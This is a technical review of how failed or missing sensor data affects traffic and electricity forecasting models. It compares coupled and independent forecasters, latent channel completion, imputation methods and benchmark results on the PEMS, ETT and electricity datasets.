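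Records of real outages would replace these assumptions with measured values. One broken phone line can remove a whole stretch of road from the input. Dropping a random 10% of the detectors makes the task easier, because most of the dead ones still have a working neighbour. SensorFault-Bench limits most faults to half of the channels, but it cites a buoy on which a weak battery affected every temperature sensor at once. Real faults also overlap, for example when a detector that consistently miscounts also loses packets, but SensorFault-Bench and TS-Fault test one fault at a time.

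Outages may also coincide with unusual conditions, such as traffic jams that overload the mobile network. Tests with random gaps would then underestimate the error, because most of those gaps fall in quiet hours.

Recorded outages are hard to use for testing forecasts because the true readings are usually lost. Some meters, however, store their data and send them once the link returns. An energy company could save the input its forecaster received during such an outage, including any substitute values its software wrote, and later score the forecast against the complete record. A failed loop detector leaves no such record, but forecasts for nearby working detectors can still be scored, as can the forecast for the failed detector itself if it is repaired within the hour.

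Windmann and colleagues propose a field study that compares how models rank under simulated and recorded faults. If the two rankings agreed, operators could rely on the much cheaper simulations to choose a model. SensorFault-Bench has adjustable settings, so an operator with a fault log could replace the uniform severities with the logged ones and rerun the test.

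## Can one failed sensor spoil the forecasts for others?

When a detector fails, a coupled model can also forecast less accurately for working detectors, because it treats the failed detector's substitute value as a real reading. Tests by Hamad and colleagues suggested this for one of their four models, but their scores combined failed and working detectors. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts only for working sensors, with up to half the network's sensors failed, and also tested a repair.

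### How pooling spreads a fault

They started from SOFTS, a coupled forecaster that Han, Chen and colleagues presented in *SOFTS* (2024). The model turns each sensor's input window into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers that summarises the recent readings. It pools all the sensors' vectors into one shared vector, attaches this to each sensor's own vector and merges the two with a small network. After two rounds of pooling and merging, a final layer computes each sensor's forecast from its merged vector. Every forecast therefore depends on every sensor's window.

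Suppose there are four sensors, each vector is a single number equal to the normalised reading, and the pool is a plain average. On a very busy afternoon, all four sensors read 2, which is two standard deviations above normal. Then two of them fail, and the software replaces their readings with the training mean, 0. The pooled average falls from 2 to 1. If each forecast gives equal weight to the sensor's own reading and the pool, the forecasts for the two working sensors fall from 2 to 1.5, even though their own readings are correct. The same failure would change nothing on an ordinary afternoon, when all four read 0, so filling with the mean does the most harm when traffic or load is unusual.

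The pool in SOFTS is actually a weighted average. At each position in the vectors, a sensor's weight is proportional to e raised to its value there, so higher values count for more. In the example, the pooled value would fall only from 2 to 1.76. But if all four sensors had read −2, it would rise from −2 to −0.24, and the pool would barely reflect the lull. In a trained network, a high internal number needn't mean a high reading, so a failure during a lull or a peak can change the pool a little or a lot.

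With hundreds of sensors, a single failure usually matters little. In PEMS03, which has 358, replacing one reading of 2 with 0 would move a plain average by less than 0.006. But if one sensor has an extreme value, such as 8 at a position where the other 357 have 0, the weighting in SOFTS gives that sensor 89% of the total weight, and the pooled value becomes 7.1. One failed sensor can therefore disturb all the forecasts, but only if the data substituted for its readings produces an extreme internal value.

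Coupling can also protect the forecast for the faulty sensor itself. Han and colleagues added random noise to one PEMS03 sensor and compared SOFTS with PatchTST, an independent model. PatchTST's error rose sharply as the noise grew, while SOFTS was less affected. PatchTST can't pass noise from one sensor's window into another's forecast, so its extra error was presumably in the noisy sensor's own forecast. SOFTS could draw on the other 357 sensors for that forecast.

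### How a graph network spreads a fault

In a graph network, a fault travels along the road. The DCRNN model from *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* gives each pair of sensors a link whose weight falls with the road distance between them:

weight = e^(−distance² ÷ σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the distances, and the weight is zero beyond a cut-off. At every time step, the model mixes each sensor's new reading and running summary with those of sensors up to three links away, upstream and downstream. A fault's effect can therefore spread much further than three links by the end of the window, though it weakens with each link.

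For example, a detector with four equally distant neighbours gets a quarter of its neighbour information from each. If traffic is moving at the PEMS04 mean of 63.4 miles an hour and one neighbour's missing speed is recorded as a raw zero, the average of the four falls by about 16 miles an hour, as if a jam were forming nearby. Filling the gap with the mean would avoid this false drop.

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, disturbed the readings of one influential sensor out of 200 and measured the effect on DCRNN and two other graph networks. Random noise raised the percentage error across the network by about 2%, and a worst-case disturbance raised it by 15% to 17%. In their example, forecasts for a connected sensor on the same highway worsened far more than those for a sensor elsewhere. With random noise, no sensor's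 error grew by more than 30%, so the 2% average must include errors at sensors other than the disturbed one. Ordinary faults aren't designed to do damage, so 2% is the better guide to the effect of a noisy detector. A dead detector that reports zero could do more harm, because zero is usually further from the true value than the noisy readings in this test were.

### Half the network goes dark

Shabanpour and colleagues split each network's sensors at random into two halves and scored only the forecasts for the half that never failed. In the other half, they switched off none, 40%, 80% or all of the sensors for the whole input window and replaced each one's readings with its mean from the training data. The working sensors' readings stayed correct, unlike in the cascading faults of Zhao and colleagues.

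PatchTST served as the reference, because an independent model's error on the working half stays the same however many other sensors fail. The advantage of coupling is the percentage by which the coupled model's MSE is lower than PatchTST's:

advantage = 100 × (MSE of PatchTST − MSE of coupled model) ÷ MSE of PatchTST

The table shows this advantage for traffic flow over the next four hours. The last column is for SOFTS with the repair, Latent Channel Completion.

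| Dataset | Share of network dark | SOFTS | SOFTS with completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0% | 42.9% | 43.1% |
| PEMS03 | 40% | 8.6% | 42.9% |
| PEMS03 | 50% | −7.4% | 42.0% |
| PEMS04 | 0% | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| PEMS04 | 40% | 45.6% | 63.9% |
| PEMS04 | 50% | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| PEMS08 | 0% | 39.2% | 40.2% |
| PEMS08 | 40% | 30.2% | 42.9% |
| PEMS08 | 50% | 29.1% | 49.0% |

On PEMS03, unrepaired SOFTS did worse than the independent model. These figures imply that SOFTS's error on the working sensors grew by 88% on PEMS03, 73% on PEMS04 and 17% on PEMS08. This is clear evidence that dead sensors can spoil the forecasts for working ones, at least when very many fail at once.

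The reversal on PEMS03 also appeared at a shorter horizon, in forecasts over the next hour. Coupling improved these forecasts by 11.7% when all sensors were working but worsened them by 8.6% when half were offline. With completion, coupling still improved them by 9.9%.

### Predicting the missing vector

Latent Channel Completion repairs the dead sensor's internal vector and leaves its readings alone. During training, the method hides each sensor with a probability of 30% and puts a learned placeholder in its position. An extra block, built like the pooling step in SOFTS, then predicts the hidden vectors from the others. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

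forecast error with all the real vectors + forecast error with predicted vectors in the gaps + 0.1 × error of the predicted vectors

Without the first term, the forecasting part would never train on a complete sensor network and would be less accurate on ordinary days. In the third term, the real vectors are held fixed as targets during training, because otherwise the model could make the task trivial by giving all sensors nearly the same vector.

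In use, the monitoring system lists the dead sensors, and the block fills in their vectors before pooling. In the four-sensor example, the block would predict about 2 for each dead sensor, which would bring the pooled average back to about 2. When every sensor works, the model skips the block. Completion did not reduce accuracy on complete data in any of the three traffic networks.

On PEMS08, with completion, the error on the working sensors fell by about 15% when half the network stopped reporting. Losing information shouldn't improve a forecast, and Shabanpour and colleagues don't explain why it did. Perhaps the predicted vectors are less noisy than the real ones. Hiding some working sensors on purpose would test this.

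The method also does not use any data a sensor sent before it failed. On PEMS03, its error was 47% lower than with simple substitution when the sensors sent no data for the whole window. When they sent no data for only a quarter of the window, repeating each sensor's last reading worked much better, and the method's advantage fell to 9.4%.

### How much of the gain comes from completion?

An older repair estimates the missing readings themselves. Shabanpour and colleagues used ridge regression, which predicts each failed sensor's readings as a weighted sum of the other sensors' readings and penalises large weights. With half the sensors failed, passing these estimates to ordinary SOFTS lowered the error by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04 compared with filling in the mean. Completion lowered it by a further 13.9% and 28.6%, though it already had about 3 percentage points of that lead before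 any sensor failed.

Shabanpour and colleagues attribute the lead to an easier task, arguing that a vector has fewer dimensions than the readings it represents. But in their traffic experiments, the vector has 512 numbers and the window has only 96 readings. A more likely reason is that the completion block is non-linear and trains together with the forecaster, so it learns to supply what improves the forecast.

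The ridge method may also have been at a disadvantage because Shabanpour and colleagues seem to have fitted its weights once per network, with all the other sensors as inputs. When half the sensors are out, about half of those inputs would themselves be substitute values. Refitting the weights on the working sensors might narrow the gap.

Hiding sensors during training could also make a network more tolerant of gaps, even without completion. To separate the two effects, Shabanpour and colleagues took the trained model and withheld the list of dead sensors, so that it fell back on the means. With half the network dark, the error rose by 33.4% on PEMS03, 37.6% on PEMS04 and 31.1% on PEMS08. Completion clearly contributes a lot, but combining these figures with the earlier ones shows that training with gaps helped too. The values marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages:

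| Repair, with half the network dark | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.4% | 35.8% | 29.1% |
| Ridge regression | about 34% | about 49% | not reported |
| Training with gaps, no completion | about 23% | about 50% | about 33% |
| Training with gaps and completion | 42.0% | 63.6% | 49.0% |

On PEMS03, training with gaps accounts for about 30 of the 49 points that the full method recovered, so Shabanpour and colleagues' statement that completion "accounts for the effect" is too strong. An operator who can't add the completion block could still get much of the benefit on PEMS03 from ridge regression or training with gaps.

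### Networks where coupling is worth little

On the 321-client Electricity set, SOFTS was only 4.4% better than PatchTST with every meter working, and 4.3% better with completion after half the meters failed. The result was the same without completion. On the Traffic set, SOFTS was 0.7% better with every sensor working and 1.5% better with completion after half failed. Shabanpour and colleagues conclude that the failure of other sensors does little harm to a model that gains little from them.

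This holds for Electricity, but less well for Traffic. Withholding completion on Traffic raised the error by 7.1%, which would leave the coupled model about 5% worse than the independent one. Dead sensors can therefore add more error than working sensors removed, as they also did for SOFTS on PEMS03. In both cases, the independent model avoids this risk, and on Traffic it gives up almost no accuracy.

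The value of coupling can vary even on the same dataset. In Han and colleagues' tests, SOFTS beat PatchTST by about 8% on Electricity and 10% on Traffic. They used all 862 Traffic sensors, while Shabanpour and colleagues used 358. For Electricity, the later study gave the models two weeks of past readings instead of four days, and a longer history probably helps an independent model more than a coupled one.

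### Choosing between coupled and independent models

Shabanpour and colleagues suggest training one coupled model and one independent model on complete data and comparing their forecasts. If coupling improves the forecasts a lot, it is worth keeping and protecting by filling in missing data. If the improvement is small, the independent model is simpler and safer. The test takes little effort and needs no record of past outages, but the result depends heavily on which independent model is used.

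PatchTST may be too weak a baseline here. In Han and colleagues' tests, SOFTS beat it by 24% on PEMS03, 30% on PEMS04 and 31% on PEMS08, averaged over four horizons, which is well below the 39% to 63% in the later study. PatchTST also received only the past eight hours of readings, so some of what the pool supplied may have been information about the time of day.

A stronger independent model is STID, a simple network that also receives the sensor's identity, the time of day and the day of the week. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, list published errors for STID and several graph networks, averaged over the next hour:

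| Dataset | STID, MAE | Best graph network, MAE |
|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.12 | 2.88 |
| PEMS03 | 15.33 | 14.59 |
| PEMS04 | 18.35 | 18.32 |
| PEMS07 | 19.61 | 19.49 |
| PEMS08 | 14.21 | 14.10 |

On the last three datasets, the graph network's lead is less than 1%, so even a modest number of dead sensors could make STID the better choice. Martin and colleagues also found that a sensor's own past predicts its future much better than its neighbours' past does. *SOFTS* wasn't in this comparison, and coupling may help more at longer horizons, as it did on PEMS03.

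Dead sensors are another reason to use independent models, which forecast each sensor from its own data. *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (2023) had already found that independent models usually beat coupled ones by a significant margin, because coupled models can represent more complex patterns but perform poorly when those patterns change.

The choice of model also depends on how often sensors fail. For four-hour forecasts on PEMS03, the published figures imply that unrepaired SOFTS has a lower average error than the independent model unless half the detectors are out more than about 85% of the time. For one-hour forecasts, the threshold is about 58%. An operator who cares mainly about accuracy during outages still has reason to prefer the independent model, or to switch to it when too many detectors stop reporting.

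An independent model's weakness is that it has no current information about a dead sensor. *GinAR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) set between 25% and 90% of the sensors to zero and scored the forecasts for all of them, including the dead ones. On PEMS04, the independent model STID had an MAE of 42.0 vehicles with 25% of the sensors dead and 94.7 with 90% dead. The paper's coupled model, also called GinAR, had MAEs of 22.5 and 28.2. If STID's error on working sensors stayed at 18.35, its error on the dead ones must have been between 103 and 113 vehicles at every failure rate.

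GinAR fills in a failed sensor's internal vector with a weighted sum of the working sensors' vectors, much as completion does. Shabanpour and colleagues didn't compare their method with GinAR, so it isn't clear which works better.

Using a simple weekly forecast for failed sensors might come close to GinAR's accuracy on some roads. On METR-LA, the weekly forecast in the DCRNN paper has an MAE of 4.16 miles an hour, though it misses unusual jams. STID's MAE is 3.12. With a quarter of the sensors failed, using the weekly forecast for those and STID for the rest would give an error of 0.75 × 3.12 + 0.25 × 4.16, or 3.38, while GinAR's was 3.56. With half of them failed, the combination's error would be 3.64, while GinAR's was 3.61. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that a simple fallback is enough to keep an independent model useful during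 an outage.

### Failures that nobody announces

Completion works only if the monitoring system identifies which sensors have failed. That is easy when a data stream stops. But a detector stuck at a plausible speed keeps sending data, and PeMS would label it bad only after the day was over. The system might never flag a slowly drifting meter, and the model would then use that meter's vector unchanged.

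Completion could even give such a sensor more influence. Suppose that in the four-sensor example the true value is 2 everywhere, but one sensor has drifted to 3. With all four reporting, the average is 2.25. If two of the accurate sensors then stop reporting and the block fills in each of them with 2.5, the mean of the remaining two, the average rises to 2.5, which doubles the drifting sensor's effect on the pool.

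Shabanpour and colleagues also chose the failed sensors at random. *Learning Higher-Order Interactions from Incomplete Spatiotemporal Data with Mixtures of Hypergraph Laplacians* (2026), a paper on filling in missing traffic readings, instead treats joint failures of neighbouring detectors as the realistic case. If every detector on one stretch of road fails, readings from the remaining detectors may show no sign of a jam there, and the predicted vectors would probably describe ordinary traffic.

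Each result averages only two training runs. The gap between 42.0% and −7.4% on PEMS03 is too large for chance to explain, but differences of about one percentage point mean little. Two runs could also miss an occasional fragile network, like the one PatchTST run in three that was very sensitive to faults in SensorFault-Bench.

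## Does filling the gaps before forecasting solve the problem?

Operators commonly fill the gaps in their data before forecasting. This works well for short, scattered gaps, where a straight line between the readings on either side can be more accurate than a neural network. It works less well for long outages that affect many sensors at once. The method that estimates missing readings most accurately also doesn't always produce the best forecasts.

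### Ways to fill a gap

Repeating the last reading suits a gap of a few minutes, while the average for the same hour and weekday is safer for an outage of several days. Linear interpolation can fill gaps in archived data, but not a gap that is still open when the forecast is due.

BRITS, a recurrent network from 2018, fills gaps as it moves through the record. At each step, it predicts the next reading from its running summary of earlier ones. If a measurement arrived, the network uses it, and training reduces the difference between prediction and measurement. If not, the prediction takes the empty place and feeds into the next summary. BRITS also counts the steps since each sensor last reported and shrinks the summary accordingly. In simplified form:

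share of the summary kept at this step = e^(−w × steps since the last measurement)

The network learns w. If w were 0.3, the network would keep 74% of the summary at the first missing step but only 3% at the twelfth, which is an hour into a gap in five-minute data. The estimate then drifts back to a typical level. A second pass runs backwards from the end of the record, and BRITS averages the two estimates.

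GRIN, a graph network from 2022, also works in both directions but adds the road network. It estimates a detector's missing reading from that detector's own past and from the readings and summaries of connected detectors.

Both methods build new estimates on earlier ones. When five-minute data has a four-hour gap, the last estimate in the forward pass depends on the 47 before it. Zhang, Einizade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spatiotemporal Imputation with Graph-Informed Flow Matching* that errors therefore accumulate over time and across the network.

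Diffusion models avoid this by estimating the whole gap at once. In training, the computer adds random noise to known readings, and the network learns to remove it using the other readings. To fill a gap, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Each run starts from different noise and gives a different result, so users often average several runs. The process is slow. *A Survey and Benchmarking of Spatial-Temporal Traffic Data Imputation Models* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models, including a diffusion model called PriSTI. With half the readings in PEMS04 missing, PriSTI took 8,554 seconds to fill the gaps, while BRITS took 17.

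Flow models follow a more direct path. GiFlow, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a smoothed version of the available readings instead of noise. For example, if a detector's normalised reading is missing and its neighbour reads 2, smoothing might give the missing reading a starting value of 0.6. If the true value in a training example is 1.9, the network learns to move the estimate by 1.3 along a straight line. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with suitably chosen smoothing, the average squared distance from the starting values to the true values is no greater than it would be from random noise.

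### Forecasters that use a mask

Some forecasters skip imputation and take the readings together with a mask.

The model in *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* uses only the latest real reading from each detector, looking back no more than six to ten time steps. It multiplies each reading by 0.9 once for each step between the reading and the forecast, so a current reading is multiplied by 0.9 and one from two steps (ten minutes) earlier by 0.73. Learned weights then determine how much each detector contributes to the forecasts for nearby ones. An older reading can affect detectors further away because traffic has had more time to travel.

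This is close to repeating the last reading, but with learned weights that depend on the reading's age. One drawback is that when every detector reports, the model uses only the current readings, which don't show whether a speed of 50 miles an hour is rising or falling.

The paper tested the model five minutes ahead, with 10%, 20% or 40% of the input readings set to zero at random. The comparison includes a GRU that treats these zeros as readings, and a version called GRU-I that replaces them with its own predictions. SGMN is a variant of the graph Markov network that mixes readings through patterns spanning the whole road network. The table shows the MAE in miles an hour:

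| Model | PEMS-BAY, 10% | 20% | 40% | METR-LA, 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, gaps as zeros | 1.61 | 1.79 | 2.05 | 3.43 | 3.67 | 4.04 |
| GRU-I, gaps filled | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 3.32 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| Graph Markov, 10 steps | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 3.71 | 3.79 | 3.96 |
| SGMN, 10 steps | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 3.15 | 3.31 | 3.68 |

With 40% of the readings removed from PEMS-BAY, filling the gaps (GRU-I) lowered the GRU's error by a third, and SGMN's error was 41% lower than the plain GRU's. On METR-LA at the same rate, GRU-I was better than SGMN. METR-LA already has gaps, so the true share of missing readings was above 40%. All the models in this test are weak on METR-LA by current standards. STAEformer had a lower error without added gaps, even when forecasting 15 minutes ahead.

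*Masking the Gaps* (Neog, Daw and colleagues, 2025) introduced MissTSM, which turns each reading into its own vector. At each time step, it takes a weighted sum of the vectors from the channels that reported. If three channels normally have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first drops out, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. The network first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the series, then to forecast. The calculation uses no filled-in readings, but if all the channels stop reporting at once, that time step contributes no information.

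### How researchers score imputation

Researchers score an imputation method by hiding known readings and comparing its estimates with the hidden values. A common test on traffic data hides 25% of the readings at random. Another hides 5% at random and adds outages of one to four hours at individual detectors. The main comparison in *TSRM* (2025), a paper on a small network for forecasting and imputation, averages the errors from tests with 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% and 50% of readings hidden at random.

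When readings are hidden at random, the gaps are very short. With 25% of the readings hidden, the average gap lasts 1.33 steps, or less than seven minutes in five-minute data. The chance that a given run of 12 readings are all hidden is 0.25¹², or about one in 17 million. The readings just before and just after a hidden one are both available 56% of the time.

This helps explain why filling gaps with a straight line does so well in *TSI-Bench* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 28 imputation methods. The table shows each method's MAE, in standard deviations, with 10% of readings hidden at random. SAITS is a transformer designed for imputation, and CSDI is a diffusion model.

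| Method | Traffic occupancy | Customers' electricity load | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 0.211 | 0.065 | 0.197 |
| Last reading | 0.375 | 0.104 | 0.315 |
| iTransformer | 0.226 | 0.571 | 0.263 |
| BRITS | 0.271 | 0.971 | 0.145 |
| SAITS | 0.287 | 1.377 | 0.144 |
| CSDI | 0.238 | 1.483 | 0.151 |
| Mean | 0.798 | 0.422 | 0.737 |

The electricity column comes from the meters of the 370 Portuguese clients. Several neural networks did worse on this data than filling the gaps with the mean. Du and colleagues suggest that electricity is a simpler field where traditional methods work better, but the way they split the data may matter more. They trained on September 2012 to December 2014 and tested on January to October 2011, when the file still had zeros for clients who joined later. Drawing a straight line between two of these zeros fills the gap exactly, while a network trained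 on the clients' later consumption would probably estimate a normal load. The column is therefore poor evidence of how well neural networks or simpler methods would fill gaps in the records of working smart meters.

The traffic benchmark has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues used PEMS04 and PEMS08, in which linear interpolation had already filled the original gaps. When a test hides one of those filled values, a method scores well by reproducing a straight line.

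### Why real gaps are harder

Guo and colleagues tested four patterns of loss, each with five missing rates:

| What goes missing | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Scattered single readings | Random signal loss |
| One sensor for a stretch of time | Equipment failure |
| A group of nearby sensors for one time step | Brief network interruption in an area |
| A group of nearby sensors for a stretch of time | Power failure in an area |

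They recommend BRITS for gaps shared by nearby sensors, and GCASTN, which combines a graph with attention over time, for long gaps. BRITS doesn't use the road graph, but this matters less when the neighbouring sensors are down too. IGNNK, a graph network that relies on neighbouring sensors and ignores time, did poorly when a whole group of sensors was down for an extended period. Errors changed little until about 50% of the data was missing, but rose sharply at 70% and 90%.

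Du and colleagues also found that continuous gaps were harder to fill than scattered ones. Real outages can last far longer than the four hours in the common traffic test, and a broken phone line can cut off data from many detectors at once. When 25% of readings are hidden at random, a detector and its four nearest neighbours all lack data at the same moment only 0.1% of the time, but a line failure may leave all five without data for days.

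The time of day matters as well. On PEMS04 with half the readings hidden at random, Guo and colleagues compared the quarter of test windows in which flow varied most with the quarter in which it varied least. The errors are MAEs in vehicles per five minutes:

| Method | Most variable windows | Steadiest windows |
|---|---|---|
| GCASTN | 22.8 | 7.3 |
| ImputeFormer | 24.3 | 7.5 |
| BRITS | 25.6 | 10.2 |
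| PriSTI | 30.8 | 11.2 |
| LAST, presumably the last reading | 34.0 | 11.4 |

GCASTN's absolute error was three times as large in the variable windows. Its percentage error was smaller there, at 8.8% compared with 18.3%, because those windows contain much heavier traffic. But controlling how many cars enter a freeway depends on the number of vehicles, so the absolute error matters. An average over all windows doesn't show that this error is larger in the variable ones.

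Most of these tests also make the task easier than it is in live operation, because BRITS, GRIN and linear interpolation all use readings from after the gap. If a speed falls from 54 to 42 miles an hour and the reading in between is lost, linear interpolation gives a sensible estimate of 48, but a live system has to fill the gap before the 42 arrives.

Researchers can hide only readings that arrived, so this kind of test cannot show what happens when a gap depends on the missing value. In the earlier example of a power cut that disconnects 20 of 50 houses, an imputation model trained on working meters would estimate a normal evening load for homes that are drawing no power, even if its benchmark score were excellent.

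### Do better estimates give better forecasts?

Neog and colleagues compared MissTSM with other forecasting models after removing 60% of the readings at random or 70% in a pattern that rose and fell over time. For the other models only, they filled the gaps with SAITS or with a spline, a smooth curve through the remaining readings. The table shows the MSE, averaged over four horizons from 96 to 720 steps. ETTh2 is an ETT file with hourly readings, and ETTm2 is one with readings every 15 minutes. The rows without gaps show PatchTST's result on the complete data.

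| Dataset | Readings removed | MissTSM | PatchTST after spline | PatchTST after SAITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | None | 0.278 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| ETTh2 | 60% random | 0.279 | 0.345 | 0.449 |
| ETTh2 | 70% periodic | 0.291 | 0.381 | 0.609 |
| ETTm2 | None | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| ETTm2 | 60% random | 0.272 | 0.265 | 0.390 |
| ETTm2 | 70% periodic | 0.274 | 0.269 | 0.475 |
| Weather | None | 0.238 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
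| Weather | 60% random | 0.257 | 0.256 | 0.246 |
| Weather | 70% periodic | 0.290 | 0.255 | 0.245 |

The choice of filling method mattered more than whether the forecaster filled the gaps at all. With 60% of the readings missing, the spline raised PatchTST's error by 5% on ETTh2 and 3% on ETTm2, while SAITS raised it by 36% and 52%. Yet SAITS had the lowest imputation error on the related ETTh1 data in *TSI-Bench*. On the weather data, SAITS was slightly better than the spline.

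MissTSM was clearly best on ETTh2, but it was already ahead when no data were missing. Across all three datasets and four horizons, PatchTST with spline filling had a better average rank than MissTSM (2.1 versus 2.7 with random data loss, and 2.4 versus 4.1 with periodic data loss). Neog and colleagues' charts of several forecasters show results with SAITS filling, which makes the advantage of skipping imputation look larger than it is on the ETT data.

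The spline may have had an unfair advantage because it uses readings on both sides of a gap. If researchers fill a series before cutting it into windows, the filled values at the end of a window can depend on readings from the forecast period. With 60% random loss, a channel's last reading is missing in 60% of windows.

MissTSM's error on ETTh2 was practically the same with 60% of the readings missing as with none. This is due as much to the test as to the model. Hourly readings change gradually, so when they are missing at random, the remaining 40% still show the daily cycle and the trend, whereas a two-day outage would remove both.

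Du and colleagues' forecasting results also show that the most accurate filling isn't always the most useful. When half the readings in ETTh1 were hidden at random, filling them with a network called the Nonstationary Transformer improved several models' forecasts. Yet when 10% were hidden, the network's imputation error on the same data was 0.359, worse than repeating the last reading. XGBoost, a decision-tree method that can handle gaps by itself, forecast less accurately on unfilled data than the transformers did on filled data. That comparison changes both the filling and the forecaster, so it doesn't show how much filling alone helped.

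In a separate regression test on ETTh1 with half the readings hidden in blocks, XGBoost had an MAE of 0.826 after filling by BRITS and 1.395 after linear interpolation, so a better method can help a lot when gaps are long. With random gaps, filling by M-RNN led to the lowest error, 1.070, compared with 1.175 for SAITS. But M-RNN had been one of the least accurate imputation methods when 10% of readings were hidden, and its imputation error of 0.789 was worse than that from inserting the mean. Regression errors of around one standard deviation are very large, so these results may not carry over to a good forecaster.

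Neog and colleagues found that forecast errors tended to rise with imputation errors. The relationship is loose because a forecasting model doesn't depend equally on every reading. An imputation method can have a low average error and still get the last reading before a peak wrong, which matters most for the forecast. Training the imputation together with the forecasting model, as in Latent Channel Completion, avoids this mismatch between imputation error and forecast error.

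None of these experiments shows whether filling gaps in household smart-meter data improves load forecasts. Du and colleagues measured the accuracy of the filled values for the Portuguese clients, but tested forecasting on data from an electrical transformer. A household's load is far less smooth than a transformer's, and interpolating between neighbouring readings cannot recover a missing short rise in use, such as half an hour of cooking.

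### Training for the loss of auxiliary inputs

Many load and price forecasters also use auxiliary inputs, such as weather forecasts, and these can fail too. *Exogenous Dropout* (Hu and Ai, 2026) prepares a forecaster for this by removing whole inputs during training. At each training step, every auxiliary channel has a 30% chance of having all its values, including those for the forecast period, set to zero, which is the channel's training mean. The method multiplies the remaining channels by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, to keep the expected input the same.

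Hu and Ai tested the method on hourly electricity prices in five markets, forecasting 24 hours ahead from a week of past prices. The auxiliary inputs included forecasts of load and generation. In the tests, they added noise as large as each channel's standard deviation, shifted the channels by 3 to 24 hours, or removed them all. The table shows how far each model's MSE was above or below that of PatchTST using past prices alone. The second number in each cell is the result with dropout.

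| Model | Sound inputs | Noise | Shifted in time | All missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | +16% → +10% | +62% → +31% | +61% → +31% | +52% → +35% |
| CrossLinear | +16% → +17% | +62% → +32% | +49% → +24% | +51% → +29% |
| TimeXer | −18% → −17% | +34% → +25% | +19% → +7% | +28% → +13% |
| DAG | −28% → −26% | +32% → +3% | +25% → −8% | +24% → −4% |

Without dropout, the four models were 32% to 62% worse under noise than a price-only forecaster, which uses no auxiliary inputs. Dropout reduced the damage in every case and barely changed DAG's error on sound inputs. It also worked better than BoundEx, a network that Hu and Ai designed to limit the influence of bad inputs. With the same dropout, BoundEx was 11% worse than the price-only forecaster under noise, while DAG was 3% worse.

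The percentages reflect the models' differences on sound inputs as well as the effect of the faults. iTransformer and CrossLinear were already 16% worse than the price-only model on sound inputs, partly because CrossLinear's training failed in some runs. Relative to its own error on sound inputs, DAG was the most sensitive of the four. Its error rose 82% under noise, compared with 40% for iTransformer. Dropout cut DAG's increase to 40%.

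When a feed stops completely and the operator knows it, switching to the price-only model may work as well as dropout. Switching would keep DAG's full 27.5% advantage on sound inputs but give no advantage during an outage, while dropout gives 26.1% on sound inputs and 4.3% during an outage. On these figures, switching has the lower average error unless the feed is missing more than about a quarter of the time. The case for dropout is stronger with noise and timing errors, which the operator may not notice.

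Hu and Ai did not corrupt the price history itself, so their results don't show what happens when the main meter fails. They also didn't test load or traffic forecasts, and they name traffic networks as an open question.

### What a filled value hides

Without a mask that marks which readings were filled in, a forecasting model gives the same forecast, with the same margin of error, whether a value of 60 kW was measured or estimated.

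Suppose a load forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 6 kW when its latest reading is real, and a change of 1 kW in that reading moves the forecast by 0.8 kW. If the reading is instead an estimate with a standard deviation of 10 kW, it adds an error of 8 kW. Independent errors combine to:

√(6² + 8²) = 10 kW

The forecaster would still give its usual 95% range of about ±12 kW. If the errors follow a bell curve, that range would contain the true load only about 77% of the time.

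A single estimate can also be a value that hardly ever occurs. If traffic at a bottleneck moves at either 20 or 60 miles an hour, with equal probability, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 40. A forecasting model that receives 40 may predict a mild slowdown, when traffic is actually either jammed or flowing freely.

One remedy is to fill the gap several times and run the forecaster on each version. Diffusion models suit this because every run gives a different result. If a model filled the gap with 20 in half the runs and 60 in the other half, the forecasts would form two groups, and their spread would show the operator how much the forecast depends on the missing reading. Averaging the filled values before forecasting loses this information. GiFlow is faster partly because it gives one fixed answer, but Zhang and colleagues note that adding noise to its starting point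 would produce a range of answers.

A mask could also help a forecaster that predicts a range learn to widen it when recent readings are missing. The graph Markov network and MissTSM avoid invented inputs, but they predict only single values, so their forecasts don't show the operator when they are based on less data.

Du and colleagues consider uncertainty essential to evaluating imputation but say the methods for measuring it are still emerging. The reliability of a range also depends on the data used to produce it. For the feeder with the power cut, repeated fills might cluster in a narrow range around the usual evening load, far above the true load.

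## What should grid and traffic operators do about faulty data?

A grid or road operator has to act on a forecast before the true value is known, so an undetected fault in the input can lead to a wrong instruction. In the first section's example, a grid's demand, calculated from the metered output of its power stations, is 9,500 MW. Suppose the meter at a 400 MW station fails and the software records zero. Calculated demand falls to 9,100 MW, and a forecaster that relies on the latest value predicts too little demand for the next hour, so the operator schedules about 400 MW too little generation. Other stations have to cover the shortfall from their reserve, the spare capacity kept ready for breakdowns, which leaves less if one occurs. If a fault makes demand look 400 MW too high, the operator pays for unneeded generation.

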